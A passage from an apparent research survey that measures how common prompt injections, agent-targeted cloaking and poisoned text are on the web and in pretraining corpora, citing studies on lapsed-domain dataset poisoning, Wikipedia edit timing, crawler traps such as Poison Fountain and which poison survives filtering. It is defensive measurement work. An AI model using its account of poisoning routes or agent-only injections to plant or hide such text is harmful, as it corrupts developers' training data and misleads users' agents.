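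These prompts differ from the injections in the archive scans because the user sends them, usually without reading them. They are in a link's address and use promotional language, so a search for override phrases would probably miss them. The report is good evidence that ordinary businesses, not only pranksters and criminals, write text to influence AI systems. But the number of companies depends on how many links Microsoft examined and whose traffic they came from, so it is not a rate.

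Telemetry could in principle show how often agents open pages with planted text, which archives cannot. A company would have to publish how many visits it checked, how many were made by AI agents, and how many of those reached a confirmed injection. Even then, the result would cover only its own customers, whose web filters may already block many bad sites. Published figures generally lack these totals, so they show that certain attacks exist but give little indication of how common those attacks are.

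### Visible or hidden

The sources also seem to disagree about whether people can see the injections. Unit 42 reports visible text as the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues class 87% of their injections as invisible and only 1.5% as visible. The rest had disappeared or could not be checked.

Headers explain part of the difference. They account for half of the archive injections and are always invisible, but Unit 42 does not include them among its delivery methods. Another part comes from the definition of visible. Both examples of visible text in Unit 42's case list are in page footers. The off-screen test that Khodayari and colleagues used may class such footers as hidden, which would help explain why footers hold no more than 1.3% of the injections they class as visible. Their contrast test also classes some legible text as hidden.

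Of the 2,703 injections they found hidden in ordinary page text, another page element covers 1,860, so at most 843 count as hidden only because of the contrast or position test.

| Injections with known visibility | Total | Visible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13,718 | 236 | 1.7% |
| Without headers | 5,831 | 236 | 4.0% |
| Without headers, if all 843 doubtful cases are visible | 5,831 | 1,079 | 18.5% |

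The share in the last row is still only half of the 37.8%. Repetition may explain some of the remaining gap. In ordinary page text, visible injections make up 8% of the instances whose visibility is known, but they occur on 34 hosts, compared with 139 for hidden ones. A company that records each site once or twice would therefore find a larger visible share than a study that counts every instance.

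The wording probably matters too. One of the visible footers in the Unit 42 list promotes a fake betting site as the official and only trusted one, in language close to ordinary advertising. A phrase search would probably miss it. People who write visible injections may tend to avoid obvious commands because human visitors might notice them. If so, the archive scans will miss a larger share of visible injections than of hidden ones, and 87% will be too high for injections in general.

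## Cloaking: comparing what different visitors are shown

Archive scans and most of the narrower counts examine one copy of each page, but a website can send different versions to different visitors, which researchers call cloaking. If a site showed an instruction only to AI agents, an archive would probably hold the ordinary page, so neither a phrase search nor a careful reader would find the instruction there.

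A differential crawl can expose cloaking by fetching the same address under several visitor identities and comparing the results. Researchers developed the method in the 2000s to study spammers who showed search engines a page full of popular keywords but showed something else to people who clicked on the result. It is hard to tell which differences are deliberate, because many pages change between any two visits.

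### Deliberate differences and ordinary changes

Suppose a page shows one of four adverts at random. A crawler's copy and a browser's copy will have different adverts 75% of the time, even though the site treats both visitors alike. A researcher can reduce these false alarms by fetching the page twice as a crawler and twice as a browser, then counting only words that appear in both copies of one kind and in neither copy of the other. The adverts then cause a false alarm 23% of the time. Ignoring differences of only a few words removes many of the remaining false alarms.

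A 2005 study by Wu and Davison is the earliest on cloaking known to Wang, Savage and Voelker (*Cloak and Dagger*, 2011). Wu and Davison used this four-copy comparison on 47,170 pages from the top Google results for 257 popular searches. They counted a page as cloaked if more than eight words differed consistently. In hand checks, this rule had 90% precision and 88% recall.

The rule flagged 4,083 pages, about 9%, but not all were meant to deceive. A site may, for example, leave adverts out of the copy it sends to a crawler. Wu and Davison read 100 of the flagged pages and judged 33 manipulative and 35 acceptable, but couldn't decide about the other 32. Manipulative cloaking therefore affected about 3% to 6% of these search results.

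They also estimated that about 3% of 250,000 pages in or near the results of 412 other searches were cloaked in some way. They based this estimate on hand checks of 300 pages, because the automatic test for this set used only three copies and was much weaker, with a precision of 58% and a recall of 67% at one of its best settings.

Wang and colleagues visited each address as a person who had clicked on a search result, as Google's crawler, and as a person who came directly. Comparing the first two visits is enough to detect cloaking. The direct visit shows what the site's owner would see, which matters because spammers often hide their pages on hacked websites whose owners notice nothing unusual. In one measurement, about 35% of the cloaked results showed all human visitors the same page, and most of these were not malicious. Sites that also showed people arriving from a search a different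 page from direct visitors were nearly always malicious.

Wang and colleagues used three filters to exclude pages that differed because of ordinary changes. They first discarded the nearly 90% of addresses where the person's copy and the crawler's copy differed by 10% or less. They then compared the person's copy with the snippet, the short excerpt shown under each search result. The snippet comes from the page that the real crawler received, so if it matches what a person sees, the page is probably not cloaked. This removed 56% of the remaining addresses. Finally, they compared the HTML structure of the two copies, because blogs and news sites often change their text but rarely change their layout.

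A manual check of flagged results found that 29 of 317 from Google (9%) and 9 of 75 from Yahoo (12%) were benign. These sites did send different content to crawlers and people, but for harmless reasons.

In *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (2016) fetched each address three times with each of 11 visitor profiles. They used the repeated fetches to measure how much a page changes for the same visitor, and a classifier to compare the differences between profiles with this natural variation. The classifier also has to recognise harmless differences, such as a simpler page for phones.

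They tested the classifier on 75,079 addresses of popular sites, which they assumed to be clean, and 19,867 addresses of counterfeit shops known for cloaking. It labelled 95.5% of them correctly, but calling every address clean would have been right 79% of the time. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of the clean addresses and missed 18% of the cloaked ones.

The 0.9% is the share of clean pages that the classifier wrongly flags, so it cannot be compared with the 9% that Wang and colleagues report, which is a share of flagged pages. If 100 of 10,000 pages were cloaked, the classifier would find 82 of them and wrongly flag 89 others, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

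Invernizzi and colleagues think the true error rates are lower than the measured ones, because some of the supposedly clean sites carried cloaked adverts and some of the counterfeit shops did not cloak. Other errors were real and came from the crawl. Some pages changed between fetches that were too far apart, and some connections failed.

### How search terms set the rate

Most cloaking studies find their pages through search engines, so the cloaking rate they report depends on what the researchers search for. Between March and August 2011, Wang and colleagues collected 47 million search results for trending topics and for drugs that online pharmacies sell. Invernizzi and colleagues searched for luxury goods, and used weight-loss products and popular apps to find adverts. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) tracked drug-related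 searches from 2010 to 2013 and counted results that redirect people to another site, a trick closely related to cloaking.

| Study | What the researchers sampled on Google | Share cloaked or redirecting |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Results for trending topics | about 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Results for drugs, all queries | 9.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Results for drugs, median query | 7% |
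| Wang and colleagues | Results for drugs, worst query | 61% |
| Invernizzi and colleagues | Results for luxury goods | 11.7% |
| Invernizzi and colleagues | Adverts for weight-loss products and apps | 4.9% |
| Leontiadis and colleagues | Results for drugs | 38.8% |

The overall rate in such a study averages the rates for each query, weighted by how many results the query contributes. It therefore depends on the mix of queries and doesn't measure how common cloaking is on the web, or even in Google's results as a whole. If half the results in the 2011 study had come from trending topics and half from drug searches, the combined rate would have been about 5.3%. With nine trending results for every drug result, it would have been 1.9%.

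A few queries can dominate the average. In the 2011 study, 23% of the search terms produced 80% of the cloaked results on Google. If every term returned about the same number of results, the cloaking rate for that 23% was roughly 13 times the rate for the other terms.

Even the figure for trending topics is biased upward as an estimate for popular searches, because of how Wang and colleagues chose their search terms. They tried several other sources of popular terms, including lists from eBay and Amazon, but dropped them because they turned up few or no cloaked results. They also added terms suggested by Google's autocomplete, which produced 3.5 times as much cloaking as the trending terms alone. Both choices make sense for a study of how cloaking works.

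Later citations can raise the figure further. Invernizzi and colleagues give the earlier estimate for trending searches as 2.2%, but that was the peak, on 12 April 2011, and about twice the average.

Their own searches targeted risky terms to avoid wasting bandwidth on harmless pages. Visokay and colleagues corrected for false alarms and misses when measuring AI-written text. If the classifier made errors at the same rates as in the test, the same correction would raise the 11.7% to about 13.3% and leave the 4.9% unchanged. This change is much smaller than the differences between kinds of search, so a better detector would do little to make these figures representative.

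Sampling through searches has one advantage over sampling from an archive, because it favours pages that people, and AI agents that start with a search, are likely to see. A useful estimate would need a sample of the queries that agents send, weighted by how often they send them. A study that searched only for cryptocurrency services might find many campaigns like the ones Zscaler described, but its results would be of little use for estimating how often an agent that looks up recipes encounters planted text.

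For trending topics, Wang and colleagues found about half as many cloaked results in Google's first ten positions as in positions 31 to 40, so an agent that opens only the first few results would encounter fewer of them than the overall rate implies. But for drug searches, cloaked results were spread evenly over the top 100.

### Nearly four years of search poisoning

Leontiadis and colleagues studied attacks in which criminals hack ordinary websites, get them into the results for drug searches, and redirect people who click to an unlicensed pharmacy. The researchers ran 218 queries on Google between April 2010 and September 2013. Their trend analysis begins in November 2010 and covers 1.6 million results, of which 38.8% redirected visitors. The daily share ranged from 8.7% to 61.7%. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of the results.

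Redirecting results were the largest category for every type of query, so the high share is not explained only by people looking for illegal shops. Of the 218 queries, only 26 clearly suggested an illicit purpose, and 75 were harmless, such as questions about side effects. The finding therefore applies to drug searches in general, but not to searches on other subjects.

It is still far above the 9.4% that Wang and colleagues found for drug searches in 2011, even though redirecting results already made up about 30% in late 2010. The two teams used different queries, and Leontiadis and colleagues checked at most the top 32 results, while Wang and colleagues checked the top 100. Leontiadis and colleagues also counted hacked sites that redirect visitors, whereas Wang and colleagues counted pages whose copies differ. Evidently, two careful studies of the same subject and search engine can differ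 by a factor of three or more.

Researchers running a long study also have to cope with changes in their collection tools. In October 2011 Leontiadis and colleagues switched to a new collection system, and Google soon restricted how many queries they could run. They resampled their older data to match the smaller new sample. In April 2012 they improved the crawler to recognise more kinds of redirection. They have complete data for 1,004 of the study's 1,254 days.

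The share of redirecting results rose from about 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Both changes fell within this period, so some of the increase may come from better detection. But the share had already risen sharply between April and June 2011, before either change, so at least part of the growth was real.

In 2013 the share fell by roughly 20 percentage points, and the researchers asked whether attackers had moved to methods that the crawler missed. They could check because, since April 2012, they had visited each page once as a search crawler and once as a browser, and saved the beginning of its source code each time. Malware scanners flagged 19.5% of the results that the study had left unclassified. In 2013 these amounted to at most 7% of all results, too few to explain the fall. Researchers who count planted text would also benefit from saving copies of pages, since they could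 search them again whenever they learned of a new wording.

The study also measured how long the hacked sites kept redirecting, following each one forward from when it first appeared. This avoids the survivor bias in looking back from a single crawl, but some sites are still redirecting when the study ends. Leaving them out would make lifetimes look too short. The Kaplan–Meier method uses them for as long as they were under observation:

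share surviving = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n₁ is the number of sites under observation at the start of the first day, d₁ is the number that stop that day, and later days follow the same notation. Suppose 10 of 100 sites stop on the first day, and observation of another 20 then ends. If 7 of the remaining 70 stop on the second day, the estimated share surviving is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

Of the 26,673 infections in the study, 1,178 were still active at the end. The median lifetime was 19 days, but 17% lasted at least six months. An infection counts as over when the site stops redirecting or disappears from the search results.

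A page can stay cloaked and dangerous long after most searchers or agents have stopped finding it. Wang and colleagues found that nearly 40% of cloaked results for trending topics left Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of all results, but more than 80% of the cloaked pages were still cloaked a week later.

### Pages served to AI agents

Some websites already distinguish AI systems from other visitors. In the scan of HTTP headers described earlier, Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had classed the visitor as an AI bot. The visitor was Common Crawl's crawler, and 136 of the sites classed it as an AI bot. This doesn't show that the sites send AI bots different text, since a site might use the label only to count its traffic.

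Researchers have proposed showing text only to AI agents, both as an attack and as a defence. Reports from 2026 describe real pages that served sponsored or false content only to AI systems. In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues wrote that the defensive use was recent and not yet widely adopted. A developer's probe of 300 sites found a handful of plain-text versions for machines and one hidden passage.

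Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) appear to have run the first large crawl as both AI agent and browser, described in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*. They visited the 10,000 most popular sites in the Tranco ranking and a sample of less popular ones, and fetched each site's home page and up to two other pages. They fetched each page first and last as an ordinary browser, and in between under 15 other identities in random order. These included AI assistants, AI crawlers, search crawlers, another browser and an unknown research bot. All the fetches of a page took one to two minutes.

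To separate deliberate differences from ordinary changes, Chen and colleagues calculated a score for each agent copy A from the two browser copies, B₁ and B₂:

score = the smaller of d(B₁, A) and d(B₂, A), minus d(B₁, B₂)

The distance d is 0 if two copies have the same main text and 1 if their main texts have nothing in common. Suppose the browser copies differ from each other by 0.10, and the agent's copy differs from them by 0.35 and 0.30. The score is then 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

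A third browser fetch, at a random point in the sequence, served as a placebo. Site operators had no reason to treat it differently from the other browser visits, so any high score was noise. Chen and colleagues set thresholds that the placebo would exceed on no more than 1% of sites, choosing them on half of the sites and testing them on the other half. Without this calibration, a comparison would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance, about as many as it flagged for the AI identities.

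Chen and colleagues also needed to find small additions. The first filter that Wang and colleagues used would have discarded a long page with one extra sentence as nearly identical, so Chen and colleagues counted the words in new sentences separately, after subtracting the amount of text that usually changes. The method found 97% of the differences they planted in a test.

Refusals were far more common than altered pages. When the crawler used the name of ChatGPT's page-fetching agent, it received the same page as the browser on 74% of the popular sites, a different page on 5%, and a refusal on 21%. Across all the AI names, 18% to 28% of sites refused, compared with 5.7% for the unknown bot and 0.5% for the other browser. Sites had not declared 88% of the refusals to AI page fetchers in robots.txt, so the blocking counts discussed earlier, which rely on that file, miss most of them.

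Most of the altered pages were probably not aimed at AI in particular. Content differed on 3.2% to 4.6% of sites for the AI names and on 2.9% for the unknown bot, a gap of 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. An altered page can also be harmless, such as a version that works without scripts.

Only four sites showed text addressed to AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. Four in 10,000 would be 400 per million, with a 95% interval from about 110 to 1,000. This is the closest thing to a published prevalence figure for agent-only text, but it covers any wording addressed to AI systems, a much broader category than injections. Because such text is so rare, most pages that an automatic comparison flags will be false alarms, so people still have to read them.

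The crawl can also miss harmful text that a site sends only to a company's real agent, because an imitation agent will receive the ordinary page and the comparison will find no difference. This limitation mattered less for search spam. Wang and colleagues tested 20,000 cloaked addresses and found that more than half could distinguish an imitation crawler from Google's real one. Their comparison still worked because the sites showed the harmful page to people, and researchers can easily visit as people.

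Chen and colleagues could not fetch pages from the AI companies' own networks, but they asked a working Claude fetcher to retrieve 326 addresses. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation. If the same proportion applied to ChatGPT's agent, the refusal rate of 21% would fall to about 5%. The 21% therefore better reflects how sites treat visitors who cannot prove who they are than what ChatGPT's users experience. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) reports that some chatbots fetch pages under ordinary browser names, so the comparison also covers only part of agent traffic.

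These results suggest that cloaking hides little from archive counts. Of 77 sites with wording directed at agents, 76 also showed it to browsers. This count must use a different criterion from the one that found four sites with agent-only text. The one exception is 1.3% of the sites, with an upper 95% confidence limit of about 7%. If injections followed the same pattern, correcting for cloaking would raise the published rate of about 8 pages per million by less than a tenth. That change is small compared with the uncertainty from a few sites with hundreds of affected pages.

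An archive may contain some agent-only text, since the sites in the header scan mostly treated Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot. But with only one copy of each page, nobody can tell which text that is. AI companies are in the best position to find out, because they could run the same comparison from their own networks, where websites would receive requests from the real agent.

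## Searching for poisoned text in pretraining corpora

A poisoned document can affect a model only if it reaches a pretraining corpus, and counting poisoned pages on the web does not show how many do. Researchers have instead studied exposure, the share of a corpus that an outsider could alter; occurrence, how much planted text the collected pages contain; and survival, how much of that text remains after the developer extracts, filters and deduplicates the pages. A corpus can be highly exposed and still contain no poison, so measuring exposure can't replace counting the planted text.

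### How much outsiders could alter

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses in how developers assemble training data. One affects datasets of captioned images. Publishers of these datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images, so each user has to download the images from those addresses. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, someone else can register it and put different images at the same addresses.

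The researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as lapsed if all four lookups found no record of it. They then calculated what share of each dataset's images someone could control by spending $1,000 on lapsed domains. Results for five of the ten datasets show the range.

| Dataset | Released | Images on lapsed domains | Share that $1,000 would buy |
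|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But a buyer could have controlled 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year. The last column depends on the assumed budget, so a dataset has no single exposure rate. The figures are also of little use for judging text from Common Crawl, which stores its own copy of each page.

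A lapsed domain matters only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains per dataset and recorded the requests, returning an error instead of an image. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled for that dataset and those images made up at least half of its requests to their domains. Of the 2,401 monthly visitors for CC-3M, 64 met both conditions. Across all ten datasets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months.

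The other weakness affects Wikipedia, which regularly publishes complete copies of its text for others to use. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy permanently. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of public edit history to estimate how predictable the timing of the copies was and how long bad edits lasted. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. They concluded that malicious edits could have reached the published copies of 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

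They don't expect anyone to reach these rates, because Wikipedia would limit or block anyone who made that many edits. But the calculation uses only reverted edits, and a subtle falsehood that no editor notices would last much longer than the estimate assumes.

One obvious way to plant text on an ordinary web page is to post a comment. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found them on 3.4%. The share that a stranger could alter is probably lower, because some of these sites have protections against automated posting that are not visible in a saved page. The 3.4% figure also leaves out the simplest route, which is to publish one's own website.

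### Signs of abuse, and defences

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already exploited lapsed domains by looking for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one match, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advert. Two other domains seemed to match when the researchers compared files exactly, but the original owners still held both domains.

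LAION-400M was harder to check because 183 million of its images, on 4.2 million domains, had changed by August 2022. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious. If 3,000 of the domains were a random sample, there could still be up to about 4,200 malicious ones by the rule of three. The result is good evidence against large-scale abuse, but it can't rule out a small campaign.

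The proposed defence for image lists is for the publisher to include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. The download program then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the ten datasets have since added hashes, and Carlini and colleagues built an optional check into the most popular download program. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper still lack hashes.

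The check can reject harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the images still available, most of them probably harmless.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, a malicious edit made at a random time would miss the copy about 90% of the time. Alternatively, holding each copy back for a day and applying any corrections from trusted editors would remove 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Neither defence works for Common Crawl, which has no editors to correct its pages and no trusted earlier version to compare them with.

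### Searching an open corpus

To measure how often planted text occurs in a training corpus, researchers need to search the corpus. A few developers publish theirs, and several teams have built tools for searching them. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted repeated documents and phrases in several of these corpora. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile and about half of those in RedPajama were duplicates. The most common ten-word sequences were mostly strings of punctuation, leftover page code and standard notices. A raw count of a planted phrase in such a corpus could therefore be twice the number of distinct documents that contain it.

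*Infini-gram* (2024) made phrase searches much faster with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the list. The indexed corpora have a combined 5 trillion positions, so each of these two searches takes about 43 steps.

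Counting a phrase in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. At that speed, counting all 3,963 phrases from the archive scan by Khodayari and colleagues would take under two minutes, whereas their single pass through half a crawl took about four weeks. The index takes a long time to build, but researchers can then test a new wording almost immediately.

The original index is several times as large as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index that is only 44% as large as the text but is slower to search. They indexed 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl crawls from early 2025, and released a public search page. Most phrase counts take from under a second to several seconds.

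The researchers used the index to look for test questions that had leaked into web text. They split each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and classed it as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the corpus. Twelve of the 24 tests had substantial contamination, which reached 40% for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Exact search suits this task because the researchers already had the text they were looking for.

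*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) extended the method to documents that use different words from the query. A language model suggests synonyms and related terms, and the program searches the index for them and ranks the results by relevance. In a test with 301 queries on a smaller collection, the original terms matched 70% of the relevant documents, and the expanded terms matched 85%. But the expanded terms matched an average of 3.8 million documents per query, of which only about 200 were relevant. After the program narrowed these down to 1,000, the list contained 39% of the relevant documents.

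Ruckdeschel and colleagues also ran the tool on the 4.6 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) used to train OLMo 2, an open model. A researcher could use the tool to collect many of the documents about one drug or company, but someone would still have to decide which are false, and which of those were planted to influence a model.

Researchers can search for poisoned documents by source when the wording doesn't identify them. For example, DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports material from the Pravda propaganda network in Common Crawl. Poisoned text with no known phrase or source can't be searched for in this way, and it is also hard to filter. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that poison written as ordinary text was harder to catch than poison written as sample transcripts of an agent's behaviour.

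Some detectors look for unusual patterns instead of known markers. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) used a model to convert image–caption pairs into lists of numbers, then flagged pairs that were isolated from their neighbours. In data collected from the web, this found backdoors (patterns that trigger a particular response from a model) that nobody seems to have planted deliberately. The method depends on poisoned examples standing out, and false articles in ordinary prose may not.

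### Crawler traps and Poison Fountain

Text that people publish to spoil scraped data is easier to study because they often announce what they are doing. Some run crawler traps, programs that answer unwanted crawlers with an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time and bandwidth. Two widely discussed traps, Nepenthes and Iocaine, appeared in January 2025. Nepenthes fills its pages with sentences that follow normal word patterns but make no sense together, while Iocaine produces little more than titles and links.

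Poison Fountain generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors, aiming to damage the models themselves. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the campaign asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to this material. It attracted press attention in January 2026, partly because a source had told The Register, as Futurism reported, that its members work for major US AI companies.

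Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied all three tools in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322 for errors. About 68% contained at least one, such as a made-up fact, a misused programming command or faulty logic. The reviewers agreed closely (kappa 0.92). If the sample is typical, nearly a third of the "poison" contains no error that a careful reader would notice. Six language models given the same instructions agreed much less with the reviewers (kappa 0.16 to 0.57), so they could not reliably do this check across a whole corpus.

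These tools can keep producing text indefinitely. When Zhang and colleagues crawled an ordinary test site, they ran out of pages after 395 requests. In a local copy of Iocaine, 5,053 addresses remained uncrawled after 1,500 requests. The number of trap pages in an archive therefore depends mainly on how soon the crawler stops.

There also seems to be no published count of the websites that use Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues read discussions in 25 Reddit communities and found about a dozen threads that included a claim that someone had installed the tool. The developer wrote more than half of the posts in the campaign's own Reddit community. This suggests a small core of active people, but website owners could use the service without mentioning it on Reddit.

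To see what had reached Common Crawl, the researchers started with eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as sources of such text. They downloaded every page archived from those addresses in six crawls between January and June 2026 and checked its content.

| Source | Saved copies | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |
| A Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
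| A blogger's home-made trap | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |

The researchers found another 4,353 distinct documents on two sites that Iocaine's developer runs and that no Reddit post had mentioned. These documents make up 88.5% of all the spoiled text found, so the total depends heavily on which addresses the researchers knew. If each of the six crawls was about as large as the August 2026 one, the rate is roughly 0.4 spoiled documents per million pages. This is a lower bound for the archive and about a twentieth of the rate for injections.

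All the captured text came from sites run by the tools' own developers. The researchers also checked one independent installation of Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had no record of it. Ordinary websites that use these tools may be missing because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for forum software, adds hidden links to the poisoned pages, but by default it also uses robots.txt to tell crawlers not to read them. A forum could therefore serve poisoned text to every crawler that ignores robots.txt without any of it appearing in Common Crawl.

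Zhang and colleagues tested whether a phrase search could find Poison Fountain's text elsewhere. They extracted names, version numbers and code fragments from the 2,000 documents and checked which recurred. Every error the reviewers had confirmed appeared exactly once, because the service writes new text for each request. The material that did recur was genuine, such as standard licence notices, so finding it on another site would not show that the site's text came from Poison Fountain. They also tried flagging names that were absent from a reference collection of code, but this wrongly flagged 61.5% of the real names in a second collection. So they had to rely on records of where each page came from.

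### Page source and extracted text

Before training a model on a web page, a developer has to convert the page's source code into plain text. Programs called extractors do this, and they are designed to keep the main content and drop menus, hidden elements and formatting. Counting a phrase in page source will therefore give a different result from counting it in a training corpus built from the same pages.

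Khodayari and colleagues searched the raw archive files, including the HTTP headers. Extracted text omits the headers, so a search of it could find at most 55% of the injections they found in Common Crawl. Extraction would usually remove text in code comments and metadata too. White text on a white background may survive, because an extractor that works from the code alone may treat it as ordinary text. Xu and colleagues indexed extracted text, so their search page would probably give a much lower count than the archive scan, even for the same crawl.

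The choice of extractor also affects which pages remain. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three popular extractors on the same crawled pages, then applied the same filters to each result. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. For about a quarter of the larger domains, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of the pages that passed. A planted document could therefore be in one company's corpus and absent from another's, even if both companies started from the same crawl and used the same filters.

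Some hidden text survives being posted online. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 130 invisible characters on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and all of them remained in the page source on all four sites. Only 20 could still be recovered from a PDF. Hidden text is also common for innocent reasons. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 3.4% had text in their source that the site does not display. This figure excludes routine markers but includes all other hidden text, so it is not a count of injections.

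### What filters and deduplication remove

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would survive the whole process. They replaced comments on archived pages with their own text, then ran the pages through an extractor and the published filters for an open corpus, Dolma 3. Nothing went onto a live website. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

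The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The first set of filters, which checks properties such as length and repetition, passed 28.8% of the pages. The language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the pages that were left, so 5.5% of the pages got through all three. The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison mixes two denominators, since 0.13% is a share of the crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus. Filtering removes most other pages too, so if pages with comments survived as often as the rest, about 2.4% of the finished corpus (0.034 × 0.719) would contain text from a comment section. The comparison therefore probably understates the exposure. But neither 0.13% nor 2.4% measures how often text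 is actually planted, because both assume that someone posts on every page with a comment section and that every post succeeds.

The same method gives a very different result for adverts because they usually load through scripts. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, so text loaded this way never enters the archive.

Removing duplicate documents made no difference to the planted comments. This makes sense, because two pages with the same comment still differ in everything else. Deduplication works better when the whole page repeats. It would have removed most copies from the blogger's home-made trap, which served the same few pages under many addresses, but almost nothing from Poison Fountain or Nepenthes. A line in a website's footer will disappear from the corpus if the site's pages are otherwise nearly identical, but remain if each page has its own article.

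Zhang and colleagues ran text from the three tools through copies of the filtering systems behind three open corpora, and included real pages for comparison.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain (text only) | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, two versions | 5.6% and 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
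| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered pages that pass the language filter | 33.2% | 46.8% | not given |

In the last row, FineWeb keeps Poison Fountain's text less than half as often as ordinary English pages, and C4 keeps it about equally often. This is a fairer comparison than the one with the average web page, where Poison Fountain's text seems to do better under both filters, mainly because it is in English and most of the web is not.

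However, Zhang and colleagues attribute 97% of the removals to a single rule against text with too many numbers and symbols, not to errors in the text. The rule rejects genuine technical documentation even more often. Among the documents that FineWeb kept, 85% contained errors, compared with 70% before filtering, but with only 27 documents the difference could be chance.

For code, filtering made almost no difference. The filter used for StarCoder2, an open model for programming, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The share of Poison Fountain's code with errors was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% after. This matters only if somebody uploads the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers collected their data, and the study assumes that somebody does.

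Nonsense is easier to filter than plausible errors, but whether filters remove it depends on the page's format. FineWeb's filters kept 69% of the distinct pages from the home-made trap, although the text was as meaningless as that of Nepenthes. The researchers rebuilt the trap's page format, filled it with their own nonsense and changed one feature at a time. FineWeb's filters kept between 0% and 92% of the resulting pages, depending on the format.

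Developers also use trained classifiers to select high-quality pages. The classifier used to build DCLM-baseline rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Such classifiers give high scores to text that resembles good writing, as convincing false documentation does. Having a language model rewrite web pages before training is more effective against some kinds of poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed nonsense strings and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

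One trap page has definitely reached a published training corpus. Common Crawl had saved 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in 2025, before FineWeb's cut-off date. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two Common Crawl crawls, which held 36 of the 53 pages. They found one of those pages among more than 443 million documents, and its timestamp matched that of the archived copy to the second.

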